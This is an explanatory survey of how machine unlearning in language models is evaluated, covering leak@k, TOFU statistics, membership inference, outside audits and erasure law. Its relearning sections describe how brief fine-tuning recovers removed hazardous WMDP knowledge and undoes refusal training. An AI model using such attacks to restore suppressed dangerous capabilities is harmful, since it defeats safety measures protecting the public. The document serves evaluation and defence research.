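Most tests take a single reply to each question, usually the most probable one. A measure called leak@k takes *k* replies at random and counts a leak if any of them reveals the answer. If the model reveals it with probability *q* each time, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)^k

A model that reveals a fact in one reply out of 500 will almost always pass a test with one reply, but it has an 86 per cent chance of revealing the fact at least once in 1,000 replies. Rybak and colleagues found that for SimNPO, the share of TOFU questions with a leak rose from 18.5 per cent with 10 replies to 45.25 per cent with 1,000. For RMU, it rose only from 0.25 to 1.75 per cent.

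Repeated sampling also gives a model more chances to guess correctly. If a novelist could plausibly write in any of ten genres, a model that picks one at random on each try has about a 65 per cent chance of naming the right one within ten tries. A control is therefore even more important for leak@k than for a single question.

A ten-digit phone number is different because a thousand random guesses have only about one chance in ten million of including it. A model that produces the number has almost certainly learned it, so no control is necessary. If the model doesn't produce the number, that proves much less, because it might not have done so before unlearning either. Questioning a model can therefore hardly ever show that obscure personal data was removed, though it can show that removal failed.

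### Tests that supply their own answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that a check can introduce the knowledge it is meant to detect. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and used Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model released before TOFU. After fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, the model did better on other questions about people who were not in its training data. The invented authors must be similar enough that learning about some helps with questions about the rest. A model can therefore score above its starting point on the forget set without having been trained on any of it.

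A long enough prompt could have a similar effect. One automated attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before a question from WMDP, raises the chance of a correct answer. In earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, such a string brought an unlearned model to nearly 55 per cent on almost 1,300 biology questions. Feng and colleagues compare the information this would take with the information the string can hold. Each answer is one of four options, or 2 bits, and each token is one of about 32,000:

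- answers: 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits
- string: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

So the string has room for the answers, but it doesn't necessarily contain them. The attackers tuned it on fewer than ten questions, so it had little chance of picking up answers to the rest. To test whether a string could carry answers, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model until it had memorized the biology questions, tuned a string on that model, and then used the string on an ordinary copy, whose accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. The string may have carried answers from one model to the other, or it may have helped the second model use what it already knew. Either way, a higher score after such an attack doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

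The form of the answer made as much difference as the prompt. With one of these strings, a model scored 53.9 per cent on the biology questions when it chose a letter and 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer out. Another of their tests measured how short a prompt could be and still produce the right answer. NPO and RMU both looked effective when the model chose a letter. When it had to write the answer out, RMU still looked effective, but NPO made a correct answer more likely than before unlearning. Feng and colleagues conclude that a test should add as little information as possible and match the way people will use the model. Someone looking for a phone number will want the model to write it out, so a multiple-choice result is of little use in that case.

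### Comparison with a retrained model

A retrained reference model supplies the missing control, because its behaviour includes everything a model could guess without the forget set. TOFU makes the comparison with probabilities instead of written replies. For each question, it takes the probability *p*_c of a reworded correct answer and the probability *p*_w of a wrong answer with a similar structure. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software framework for unlearning experiments, give TOFU's truth ratio as

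truth ratio = min(*p*_c / *p*_w, *p*_w / *p*_c)

The ratio is 1 when the model assigns both answers the same probability and close to 0 when it assigns either one a much higher probability than the other. Because it doesn't show which answer is more probable, Dorna and colleagues use *p*_c / (*p*_c + *p*_w) to measure knowledge.

TOFU then applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the truth ratios of the two models. Let F_u(*t*) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model has a truth ratio of at most *t*, and F_r(*t*) the same share for the reference model. The test takes the largest difference between them:

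D = max over *t* of |F_u(*t*) − F_r(*t*)|

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. By convention, a value below 0.05 means the models differ. A value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference, possibly because there were too few questions.

With *n* questions for each model, a model fails the test at the 5 per cent level only if the gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/*n*), which is 0.30 for 40 questions and 0.10 for 400. The table shows how many facts an unlearned model could still remember perfectly and be certain to pass, if it matched the reference exactly on all the other questions.

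| Questions per model | Largest gap that passes | Facts the model could keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 12 |
| 400 | 0.095 | 38 |

With three questions, no model can fail the test, because the p-value is 0.10 even if the two sets of truth ratios don't overlap. A deletion request that covers an address, a phone number and a date of birth would give three questions, and a model that had forgotten nothing would pass. More questions about the same three facts would add little independent evidence.

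TOFU's smallest task has 40 questions, so a single question can change the result noticeably. In Gupta and colleagues' results, the forget quality of 0.919 for NPO and AltPO corresponds to a gap of 5/40, and the 0.765 for RMU to a gap of 6/40. Two random samples of this size would typically differ by more. The gaps can be this small because the unlearned model and the model trained without the forgotten data answer the same questions, so their truth ratios tend to rise and fall together. This makes the test even easier to pass.

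Sample size also changes how some of their other results look. They tried two methods that change only the model's input, not its parameters. ICUL adds examples with wrong answers to the prompt, and SPUL adds a trained set of numbers that steers the model away from the unwanted content. The forget quality of SPUL fell from 0.266 with 40 questions to 0.006 with 200 and about 0.001 with 400. Gupta and colleagues describe this as a collapse and left both methods out of the leak test because of it. But working back from the p-values, the gap between SPUL and the reference model was about 0.23 with 40 questions, 0.17 with 200 and 0.14 with 400. For ICUL it went from 0.20 to about 0.12. The larger forget sets had enough questions to detect the mismatch, even though it hadn't grown.

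A reference model also shows when a method has removed too much. Dorna and colleagues combined four measures into a forgetting score, where a higher score means the model retains less. The reference model, retrained without the data, scored 0.31 because it could still get some answers partly right without training on them. SimNPO scored 0.32 and gradient difference scored 0.97. A test that only rewarded low recall would rank gradient difference first, even though SimNPO was much closer to the reference model.

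For facts from pretraining, a reference model is rarely available because retraining costs too much. Hubble is an exception because it includes pairs of models trained with and without inserted text. Wei and colleagues used these pairs to test three unlearning methods, including RMU, on the largest model. They tried to remove half of the book passages and biographies that had been inserted 256 times and keep the other half. No method matched the model without insertions on the first half while preserving the second. They tested only the most frequently inserted texts, although the models were also trained on texts inserted once or four times.

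### Membership inference and the number of copies

The simplest form of membership inference uses only the probability that the model gives each text, with no need for a written answer or a reference model. Researchers usually summarise the result as the area under a curve (AUC), which is the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than a comparable text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

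A fair test needs comparable outside texts. One earlier benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's cutoff date, and an attack could separate them by date alone. Hubble's random insertions avoid this problem. Wei and colleagues tried four attacks on the model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training data. The table gives the best AUC of the four.

| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Exam questions |
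|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.571 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The table reports the best attack in each case, which makes the method look slightly better than it would in practice. An auditor with a real model would not know in advance which attack to choose.

Successful unlearning would lower the AUC from 1 to about 0.5 for biographies with 64 copies, which is easy to detect, but only from 0.571 to 0.5 for biographies with a single copy. A method that removed nothing would therefore leave the single-copy AUC almost as close to chance as a method that worked perfectly.

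Only a large number of texts can make so small a difference visible. When the true AUC is 0.5, its standard error with *m* texts from the training data and *n* from outside is

√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*))

With 10 texts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.13, so the difference of 0.071 for single-copy biographies is only about half a standard error and would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is 0.013 and the difference is easy to detect. An auditor would need roughly 130 of each for the difference to reach two standard errors.

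One person doesn't have 130 records. An auditor could invent as many comparable phone numbers as necessary, but with only one real number to test, the standard error would stay at about 0.29. Someone with a list of 1,000 deletion requests could establish that the model had treated the group as familiar and no longer does, but could not establish this for any one person on the list.

An AUC well below 0.5 is also a failure, because the model assigns lower probability to the deleted text than to text it never saw. An attacker who knows this can reverse the rule and pick out what people asked to have removed.

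### Which scores track knowledge

To compare the checks, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 small Llama models on the facts about 20 TOFU authors, in various wordings and formats, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. A good score should separate the two groups. For several scores, the table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a model trained on the facts scores higher than a model trained without them.

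| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Truth ratio (their version) | 0.95 |
| Membership inference from the text's probability | 0.93 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 |
| ROUGE with a prompt designed to get around refusals | 0.83 |
| ROUGE with the ordinary question | 0.79 |
| Probability of a reworded correct answer | 0.71 |

Word overlap, the usual basis for scoring answers, is one of the weaker measures. Models that had never seen the facts often scored as high as models that had, because TOFU's answers are long sentences and a model can match many of the words without knowing the fact. This result directly supports the concern about the Al-Kuwaiti example and shows that this kind of control is feasible on TOFU.

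Extraction strength measures how little of an answer's beginning the model needs to complete the rest exactly. If it needs only the first three tokens of a ten-token phone number, the score is 0.7.

Dorna and colleagues also checked whether scores stayed stable when they compressed unlearned models by storing the parameters with less precision. Compression adds no knowledge, so measured knowledge should not rise. On a scale where 1 means it never rose, extraction strength scored 0.95 and membership inference only 0.48. Signs of the forget set that had seemed to disappear often came back after compression. The researchers ranked extraction strength first based on this check and on how the scores behaved under further training.

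The ranking may not hold for rare data. The 60 models learned their facts through fine-tuning, and each score was an average over 400 questions. Extraction strength also depends on the model completing a text exactly, which Hubble's models seldom did for texts with few copies. Membership inference and the truth ratio can detect weaker traces, but a single record gives too little data for either.

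### What an outsider can verify

Someone who has asked for deletion usually cannot see the model's parameters, and seeing them would not show whether the data had been removed. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training on different data can produce the same parameters. For example, a model that stores only the average of its training numbers will store 4 whether it trained on 2, 4 and 6 or on 4 alone, so the stored value does not show whether 2 was in the training data.

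Each step of a language model's training depends only on the combined effect of a batch of texts, and another batch can have nearly the same effect. A developer could therefore present a model that had trained on someone's record and describe a training run without the record that would have led to almost the same parameters. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so an auditor has to check what the developer did as well as the resulting model. The problem is worse for a record that occurs only once, because its effect on the parameters is already so small.

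Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that a provider should produce evidence of deletion. For each text, the provider compares the original model's probabilities *p*₀ with the unlearned model's probabilities *p*_u, token by token:

G = average over tokens of (log *p*₀ − log *p*_u)

If G is consistently higher for the forget set than for the retain set, the provider can show that the model changed specifically on the data in the request. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven existing methods on TOFU. They checked whether each method produced this difference, made the model forget the requested data, preserved its other knowledge, and hid from outsiders which data someone had asked to delete. Every method failed at least one of these tests. NPO, for example, removed too much other knowledge, and gradient ascent often left no clear difference in G.

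Their remedy has two parts. Where the difference is missing, they train the unlearned model further until G reaches at least 6 on the forget set, which makes each token about 400 times less probable on average. To keep outsiders from noticing, they let the original model write the replies and use the unlearned model only to screen them. The system rejects any draft for which G is too high and tries again without the words that caused the problem. The remedy improved the average result for all four properties on TOFU, but on MUSE's news articles, where the forget set and the retain set have much in common, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

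The person who asked for deletion gains very little from this arrangement, because the model that writes the replies was still trained on their data, and only the provider holds both models and calculates G. Tiwary and colleagues also warn that the parameters must stay secret, since someone who obtained them might use the difference to extract the deleted text.

For rare data, producing stronger evidence of deletion also makes the model a worse match for one that never saw the data. A record that occurred once has barely raised its own probability, so a model retrained without it would give it almost the same probability as the original does, and G would be close to zero. To raise G to 6, the provider has to push the model much further from the retrained reference than it was before unlearning.

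Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, examine the model's internal changes instead. For a given set of texts, they calculate how sensitive the model's loss is to each parameter:

F_i = average over texts of (∂L/∂θ_i)²

Here L is the loss on a text and θ_i is one parameter. They then express the change in all the F_i after unlearning as a percentage of their original size, for the targeted texts, for related texts that the model should still know, and for general text. A precise method should change the F_i much more for the targeted texts than for the other two. These are the changes they found when they removed hazardous knowledge from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

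| Method | Targeted text | Related text | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% |

By an internal measure, NPO changed the model's handling of related text twice as much as its handling of the target. It had looked selective in ordinary tests, where accuracy fell by a relative 29.4 per cent on the target and 16.4 per cent on related questions. Across twelve methods, selectivity measured internally had almost no correlation with selectivity measured from test scores (−0.13). Either the internal measure detects damage that the test questions don't reveal, or it registers changes that make no practical difference. Ataee and Triantafillou don't settle which, and they don't treat an internal change as proof that knowledge has been removed.

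On TOFU, most of the researchers' runs showed almost no internal change. They consider this result ambiguous, because removing a few facts that a model learned in a brief fine-tuning run may require very little change, and a failed method would also change very little. The problem would be worse for a phone number that appeared on two web pages. The correct change might be too small to measure, and the researchers' calculation averages over samples of 200 texts, while the person who wants the number removed has only two.

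## What relearning attacks recover

A relearning attack trains an unlearned model a little further and then tests whether the removed knowledge has come back. If it has, and the new training data neither contains nor implies it, the model must still have held it in its parameters. The attacker needs access to the parameters or to a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Prompts alone can recover some answers, but further training can recover knowledge that no prompt does.

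Training on the removed fact itself is a weaker test, because it may teach the fact again. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a small experiment with a secret planted in a model. After each of four edits meant to suppress the secret, one to three training steps on it raised its probability above 90 per cent. That speed is evidence of a leftover trace only if a model that had never seen the secret would need more steps.

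Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, precisely define the removal that the attack is meant to test. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed that fact if the final parameters would be the same, apart from chance variation, had the true year been 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the answer and the unlearned parameters is zero, which means the parameters contain no information about the answer.

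### Answers revived by related text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained unlearned models on text that was related to the removed material but did not contain the answers. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to remove ten of TOFU's invented authors from Phi-1.5. They then trained the model on part of that material, leaving out everything that mentioned one chosen book by each author, and tested whether it could name the book. In another, they removed Harry Potter with Eldan and Russinovich's method and trained the model on passages without the words "Hermione" or "Granger". In both experiments, the models produced the missing names in more than 70 per cent of tests when the unlearning had been light. Heavier unlearning made the names harder to recover.

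Two further experiments used only public information. For WMDP, Hu and colleagues chose 15 questions, found online articles on the same subjects and had a language model write paragraphs of general background. None of these paragraphs answered a test question. After training on them, the models answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the answer options, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10.

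For Harry Potter, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it had memorized the text, then unlearned the excerpt. For the relearning data, they used general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that GPT-4 had written. To test the model, they gave it the first half of each of 15 80-word passages and scored how closely its continuation matched the second half, from 0 to 1.

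The table gives the results for three of the five unlearning methods. The original models scored 5.92 on WMDP and 0.84 on the Harry Potter passages.

| Method | WMDP, unlearned | WMDP, relearned | Harry Potter, unlearned | Harry Potter, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 | 6.13 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

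The Harry Potter result is more convincing, because a list of facts about the characters can't supply the next 40 words of a particular page. But the model had memorized that excerpt recently, during fine-tuning, so the experiment is weaker evidence about text learned in pretraining. The WMDP knowledge came from pretraining, but GPT-4 rated the quality of each reply, not whether it contained a specific fact. Two of the relearned models scored above the original, so the extra training may have added new knowledge or made them more likely to answer.

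In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used multiple-choice questions, which make scoring less subjective. They attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B, an open model that originally scored 64.4 per cent on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. One version had been altered with RMU, another with NPO, and the third had only been trained to refuse hazardous questions.

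| Method | After unlearning or refusal training | After 10 retain-set samples | After 5 forget-set samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% |

Training on ten samples unrelated to the forget set restored 92 per cent of the accuracy that RMU had removed on questions about dangerous biology, 66 per cent for NPO and 80 per cent for refusal training, while general exam scores changed by less than two points. Those ten samples could hardly have taught the models the answers to hundreds of questions. With 1,000 such samples, all three models recovered completely. RMU, which is supposed to remove knowledge, was easier to reverse than refusal training, which only teaches a model to withhold it.

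### Facts that do not reveal one another

Deeb and Roger designed a larger attack that still avoids teaching the answers. They collected facts that are independent of one another, so knowing when Pac-Man came out, for example, does not help anyone work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. In each test, they unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and kept the unlearning mild enough that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5 per cent.

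The tests covered three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training the model on wrong answers. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

| Facts | Where the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| General exam questions (MMLU) | Pretraining | At least 88% |
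| WMDP questions without near-duplicates | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | High for RMU, below 35% for the other two |

Even when the researchers strengthened the unlearning method RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent, retraining still brought back most of the years of major events.

Two of the three methods seem to have removed most of the birth years, which are the only random facts in the study. The birth years are also the only facts the model learned in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that this made them easier to remove. Chew and colleagues' results with pictures of real and invented people fit that explanation. The result therefore may not mean that arbitrary private details are easy to erase. None of the pretrained sets is sorted by how often its facts occur, and the events in the first set are mostly famous.

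The birth-year result also depends on a correction to the dataset. An early version accidentally gave some names two different birth years, and with that version the attack did recover the information. A reviewer's question about the result led to the mistake's discovery. In a note added to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the study, the researchers warn against relying on tests such as TOFU, though they have seen the problem with only one dataset.

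Random facts learned in fine-tuning can also survive unlearning. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the first half of a model's layers on random birth years until it answered 98 per cent correctly. They then applied gradient difference only to the second half, which left the layers that stored the facts unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, but retraining on other birth years quickly raised it to 83 per cent.

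### Recall and new learning

A rise in accuracy after relearning can include things the model has just learned, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model scores 65 per cent on a four-choice test before unlearning, 28 per cent after it and 60 per cent after relearning. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the relearned model has regained this share of the original score above chance:

(60 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 87.5 per cent

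Deeb and Roger's ratio does not subtract chance accuracy. In this example it would be 60/65, or 92 per cent, and random guessing would score 25/65, or 38 per cent. If their original model scored 65 per cent, a ratio of 88 per cent would mean that the attack recovered about 80 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy.

Now suppose that a model that never saw the removed data reaches 45 per cent after the same relearning. New learning could then account for 20 of the 35 points above chance, or 57 per cent. But the removed data gave the original model an advantage of only 20 points over this control, and the relearned model still has 15 of them:

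(60 − 45) / (65 − 45) = 75 per cent

So more than half of the gain may be new, even though three quarters of the knowledge from the removed data survived. The second calculation assumes that the original model would still score 65 per cent after the same training.

Deeb and Roger ran such a control for the birth years. A model that had never seen any of the birth years scored at most 31.2 per cent on some of them after retraining on the others. Part of the excess over 25 per cent may be luck, because this was the best result from several training settings. They could not run this control for the pretrained facts because Llama had already learned them, so the argument there depends on the facts being independent.

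TOFU is less suitable for relearning attacks because Feng and colleagues found that training a model on some of the dataset's invented authors helps it answer multiple-choice questions about others. Still, a model is unlikely to guess the exact title of a book left out of that training.

The clearest comparison with a retrained reference model comes from image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues removed 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from classifiers trained on a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50 per cent, close to that of a model retrained without them. They then trained both kinds of model further on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the removed pictures rose to nearly 100 per cent in several of the unlearned models but did not change in the retrained model.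 Both kinds had received the same extra training, so the difference must come from traces of the removed pictures left in the unlearned models.

These pictures were rare only in being atypical. The original classifier was trained on each of them 300 times, once in every pass through its training data. The attack showed nothing for ordinary aeroplanes, because the retrained model recognised them anyway.

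An unlearned model can resist relearning better than a retrained one. *UNO* (2025) compared the two in image generators, giving both the same short training on the forgotten kind of image. Every unlearned model then produced fewer such images than the retrained one on the MNIST dataset, but more on CelebA. Each figure comes from a single run, but the researchers needed the retrained model to tell a normal amount of relearning from an excessive one.

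### Models with little to recover

A model may recover little accuracy under a relearning attack either because unlearning worked or because the model no longer works at all. Ataee and Triantafillou attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the same amount of relearning and measured how many percentage points of accuracy each regained on hazardous questions.

| State after unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained |
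|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | Three less common methods | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed, but still working on general text | RMU, NPO, refusal training and two variants | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference and one other | 0 to 1.2 points |

Relearning recovered nothing in the first group because unlearning had removed nothing. In the third group, gradient ascent had reduced accuracy on hazardous questions by 55 per cent of its original value, but it had also reduced accuracy on related harmless questions by 57 per cent. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token, had risen about a thousandfold. Ranking models only by their resistance to relearning would therefore place the unchanged models and the useless ones above all the others.

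Even the collapsed models may still have the knowledge, since the attack was modest. Deeb and Roger recovered facts from a badly damaged model with more extensive retraining, and Hu and colleagues recovered answers after gradient ascent.

Attack strength matters with working models too. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (2026), also applied RMU to Zephyr-7B and retrained it on ten samples from WMDP's biology forget set. Accuracy rose to only 48.4 per cent, although Łucki and colleagues had reached 62.4 per cent with five samples. Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually took fewer samples when the relearning and unlearning data had the same format, such as when both were multiple-choice questions. A developer who tries one attack and sees little recovery may have chosen the wrong settings or the wrong format.

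### Related material for famous and rare data

None of these experiments varied how often a pretrained fact occurred. Hu and colleagues came closest with a toy experiment, in which they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on lists of common first names until it had memorized them. They placed the pair "Anthony Mark" in the lists between one and seven times, then applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained the model on the same lists cut off just after "Anthony", so "Mark" never followed it. The table shows how often the model produced the pair after this relearning.

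| Length of relearning | Pair occurred once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Recovery rose steeply with the number of occurrences, but the zero results for a single occurrence are ambiguous. The test prompts were newly shuffled lists of names ending in "Anthony". A model that had seen the pair once may have known "Mark" only as part of one list, so there may have been no general link between the names to recover. The experiment also tested only one pair of names, learned in fine-tuning.

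The usual argument is that famous data is easier to recover than rare data because an attacker can find more related text to train on. Anyone can collect thousands of pages about Harry Potter that don't quote the novels, but there may be no text about a private person beyond what was removed. *BLUR* (2025), the benchmark that combines questions about forgotten and retained subjects, found greater recovery when the relearning text overlapped more with the removed data, which supports the idea that related material helps.

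Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They point out that *BLUR*'s relearning sets differed in size, so some models received more training updates than others. When they gave every set the same number of updates and took the best result during training, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text, restored about as much as paragraphs about Harry.

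They then tested whether the form of the text matters more than its subject. After removing ten TOFU authors, they asked the model for each author's full name, given a birthplace and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, and the other contained questions asking for different authors' full names in almost the same words as the test. The second set consistently restored more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored none, even though its questions mentioned the authors by name.

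Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating the fixed wording of an answer ("The full name of the author is...") from the name itself. Unlearning lowered the probability of the fixed wording more than that of the name. Training on similar sentences about other people restored the wording and, with it, the name.

If this holds for pretrained data, obscurity protects a private record less than the usual argument suggests. An attacker would not need other pages about the person, only records in the same format, and the web is full of contact lists. But Deeb and Roger's results on birth years suggest that this conclusion is too simple. Their attack also used questions of the same form about other people, yet it recovered little after two of the three unlearning methods. They had unlearned each fact in several wordings, which could have prevented this kind of recovery, but they did the same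 with the years of famous events, and the attack recovered those.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* reports one relearning test on a secret with no related training material. The secret's probability stayed below 0.3 per cent when the researchers trained the edited model for 50 steps on data unrelated to the secret. Training directly on the secret brought it back within one to three steps, so the edit had not removed it. In this small test, recovery required the attacker to have the secret already, so they had little to gain from the attack.

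Recovery is also hard to measure for rare facts, such as a phone number from two web pages. The recovery rate divides the accuracy that comes back by the accuracy that unlearning removed, and for these facts unlearning may remove very little. If a model scores 27 per cent on a set of them before unlearning and 25 per cent after, a rise of one point counts as 50 per cent recovery. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty of their scores at up to 5.5 points, far more than that two-point drop. A recovery rate for a single phone number is meaningless, and, as with prompting, only a successful attack would settle whether the model still contains the number.

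A hazardous technical detail can be just as rare, but more has usually been written about its subject. The detail may appear in one specialist paper while hundreds of others cover the same organism or method, and the results from Hu and Łucki suggest that general text on the subject can undo unlearning. But both groups report averages over WMDP questions and don't separate common knowledge from details mentioned only once or twice. Their results therefore make it plausible, but don't show, that rare details come back along with the rest.

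Predictions made before an attack have a similar limit. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tests a score called J-Access, which estimates how accessible the removed knowledge still is. Models with higher scores regained more after relearning, even among models treated with the same method. But the score did not predict which individual facts would return, which is what matters to a person who has asked for one record to be deleted.

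### Defences against relearning

One family of defences tries to make unlearning hold even after small changes to the parameters. Fan and colleagues (2025) adapted sharpness-aware minimization for this purpose. At each step, the method searches for the small parameter change that would most restore the unwanted knowledge, then trains the model to suppress the knowledge despite that change. This should flatten the loss surface, so that an attacker's first few training steps recover little of the knowledge.

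In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach still changes the wrong part of the model. They recorded a model's internal activity on forget-set text and split it into independent directions, ordered by how much the activity varied along each. Unlearning mainly altered the few dominant directions that account for most of the variation, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. The many minor directions changed little during unlearning, but any changes in them were more likely to last.

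Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change that an attack of *T* steps reverses in a direction with variance σ²:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*)

Here *c* is a positive constant. When an attack has reversed 95 per cent of the change in one direction, it has reversed only about 3 per cent of the change in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the high-variance directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training has to use the low-variance ones.

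They tested this with Deeb and Roger's attack on WMDP's computer security questions, where the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6 per cent. The table includes CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the training updates instead of the loss. MLP Breaking unlearns by pushing the outputs of certain internal blocks away from their original directions. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that the attack recovered.

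| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| RMU + minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 87% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 76% |
| RMU + CIR + minor components | 31.7% | 43.3% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking + minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 82% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

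Targeting minor components did little by itself but helped a great deal when combined with CIR. The best combination left the model less than seven points above guessing after the attack. Its general exam score was 64.7 per cent, compared with 65.1 for the original model, so collapse cannot explain the low accuracy after the attack. In the second group, CIR without the new technique looks slightly worse than it is, because accuracy had fallen below 25 per cent and nearly five points of the recovery only brought it back to the level of guessing.

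Stronger attacks may still defeat this defence. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and broke it by trying a wider range of learning rates and training lengths. Accuracy then rose as high as when they fine-tuned the original model.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that classifiers resisted relearning better when unlearning had moved their parameters further from the original values. They tested two ways of doing this. One added random noise to every parameter and then repaired the model by training it on the retain set, and the other directly rewarded distance from the original parameters. Both greatly reduced recovery, but the most resistant models were the least accurate on new pictures. A developer might accept that loss of accuracy to remove a dangerous subject, but would be unlikely to accept it to remove one phone number.

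Yoon and colleagues propose a less drastic remedy. They had GPT-4o reword the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, so that training could not succeed by suppressing one sentence pattern. After 50 steps of unlearning with the reworded questions, the attack that had previously restored the names recovered none of them. The average score on the retain set was also higher, at 0.31 instead of 0.16, though both scores are low. The method suits short private records, since a developer can ask for the same phone number in dozens of ways.

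The minor-component defence is harder to apply to such a record because it has to estimate the directions from forget-set text. A sample of *N* tokens can vary along at most *N* − 1 directions, so ten digits stored as ten tokens give at most nine, while the model's hidden states have thousands of dimensions.

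## Removing one person's data

A request to delete personal data typically comes from one person and concerns a few records, such as a phone number that appears on two web pages. Forget sets are usually much larger. TOFU's smallest task has 40 questions, and UNLamb's smallest set has 582 facts. Unlearning barely affected that UNLamb set. Only LUME includes anything like a private record.

### The right to erasure

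Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, for example when they withdraw consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators that enforce the law. Its report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) calls this one of the data protection rights people exercise most often. In the Netherlands, 580 complaints in 2024 concerned this right, 18.6 per cent of the total, according to a law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure*. The right has exceptions. The EDPB also found that some organisations anonymise data weakly instead of deleting it.

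A language model does not store personal data in rows that an organisation can delete, as a database does. The EDPB accepts in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. It took comments until 30 October 2026, so the text may still change. An EDPB opinion from December 2024 was stricter about data that a developer had no right to use. Techzine's *EU declares when an LLM may use personal data* reports that a model trained on such data is probably unlawful to use unless the developer has properly anonymised it.

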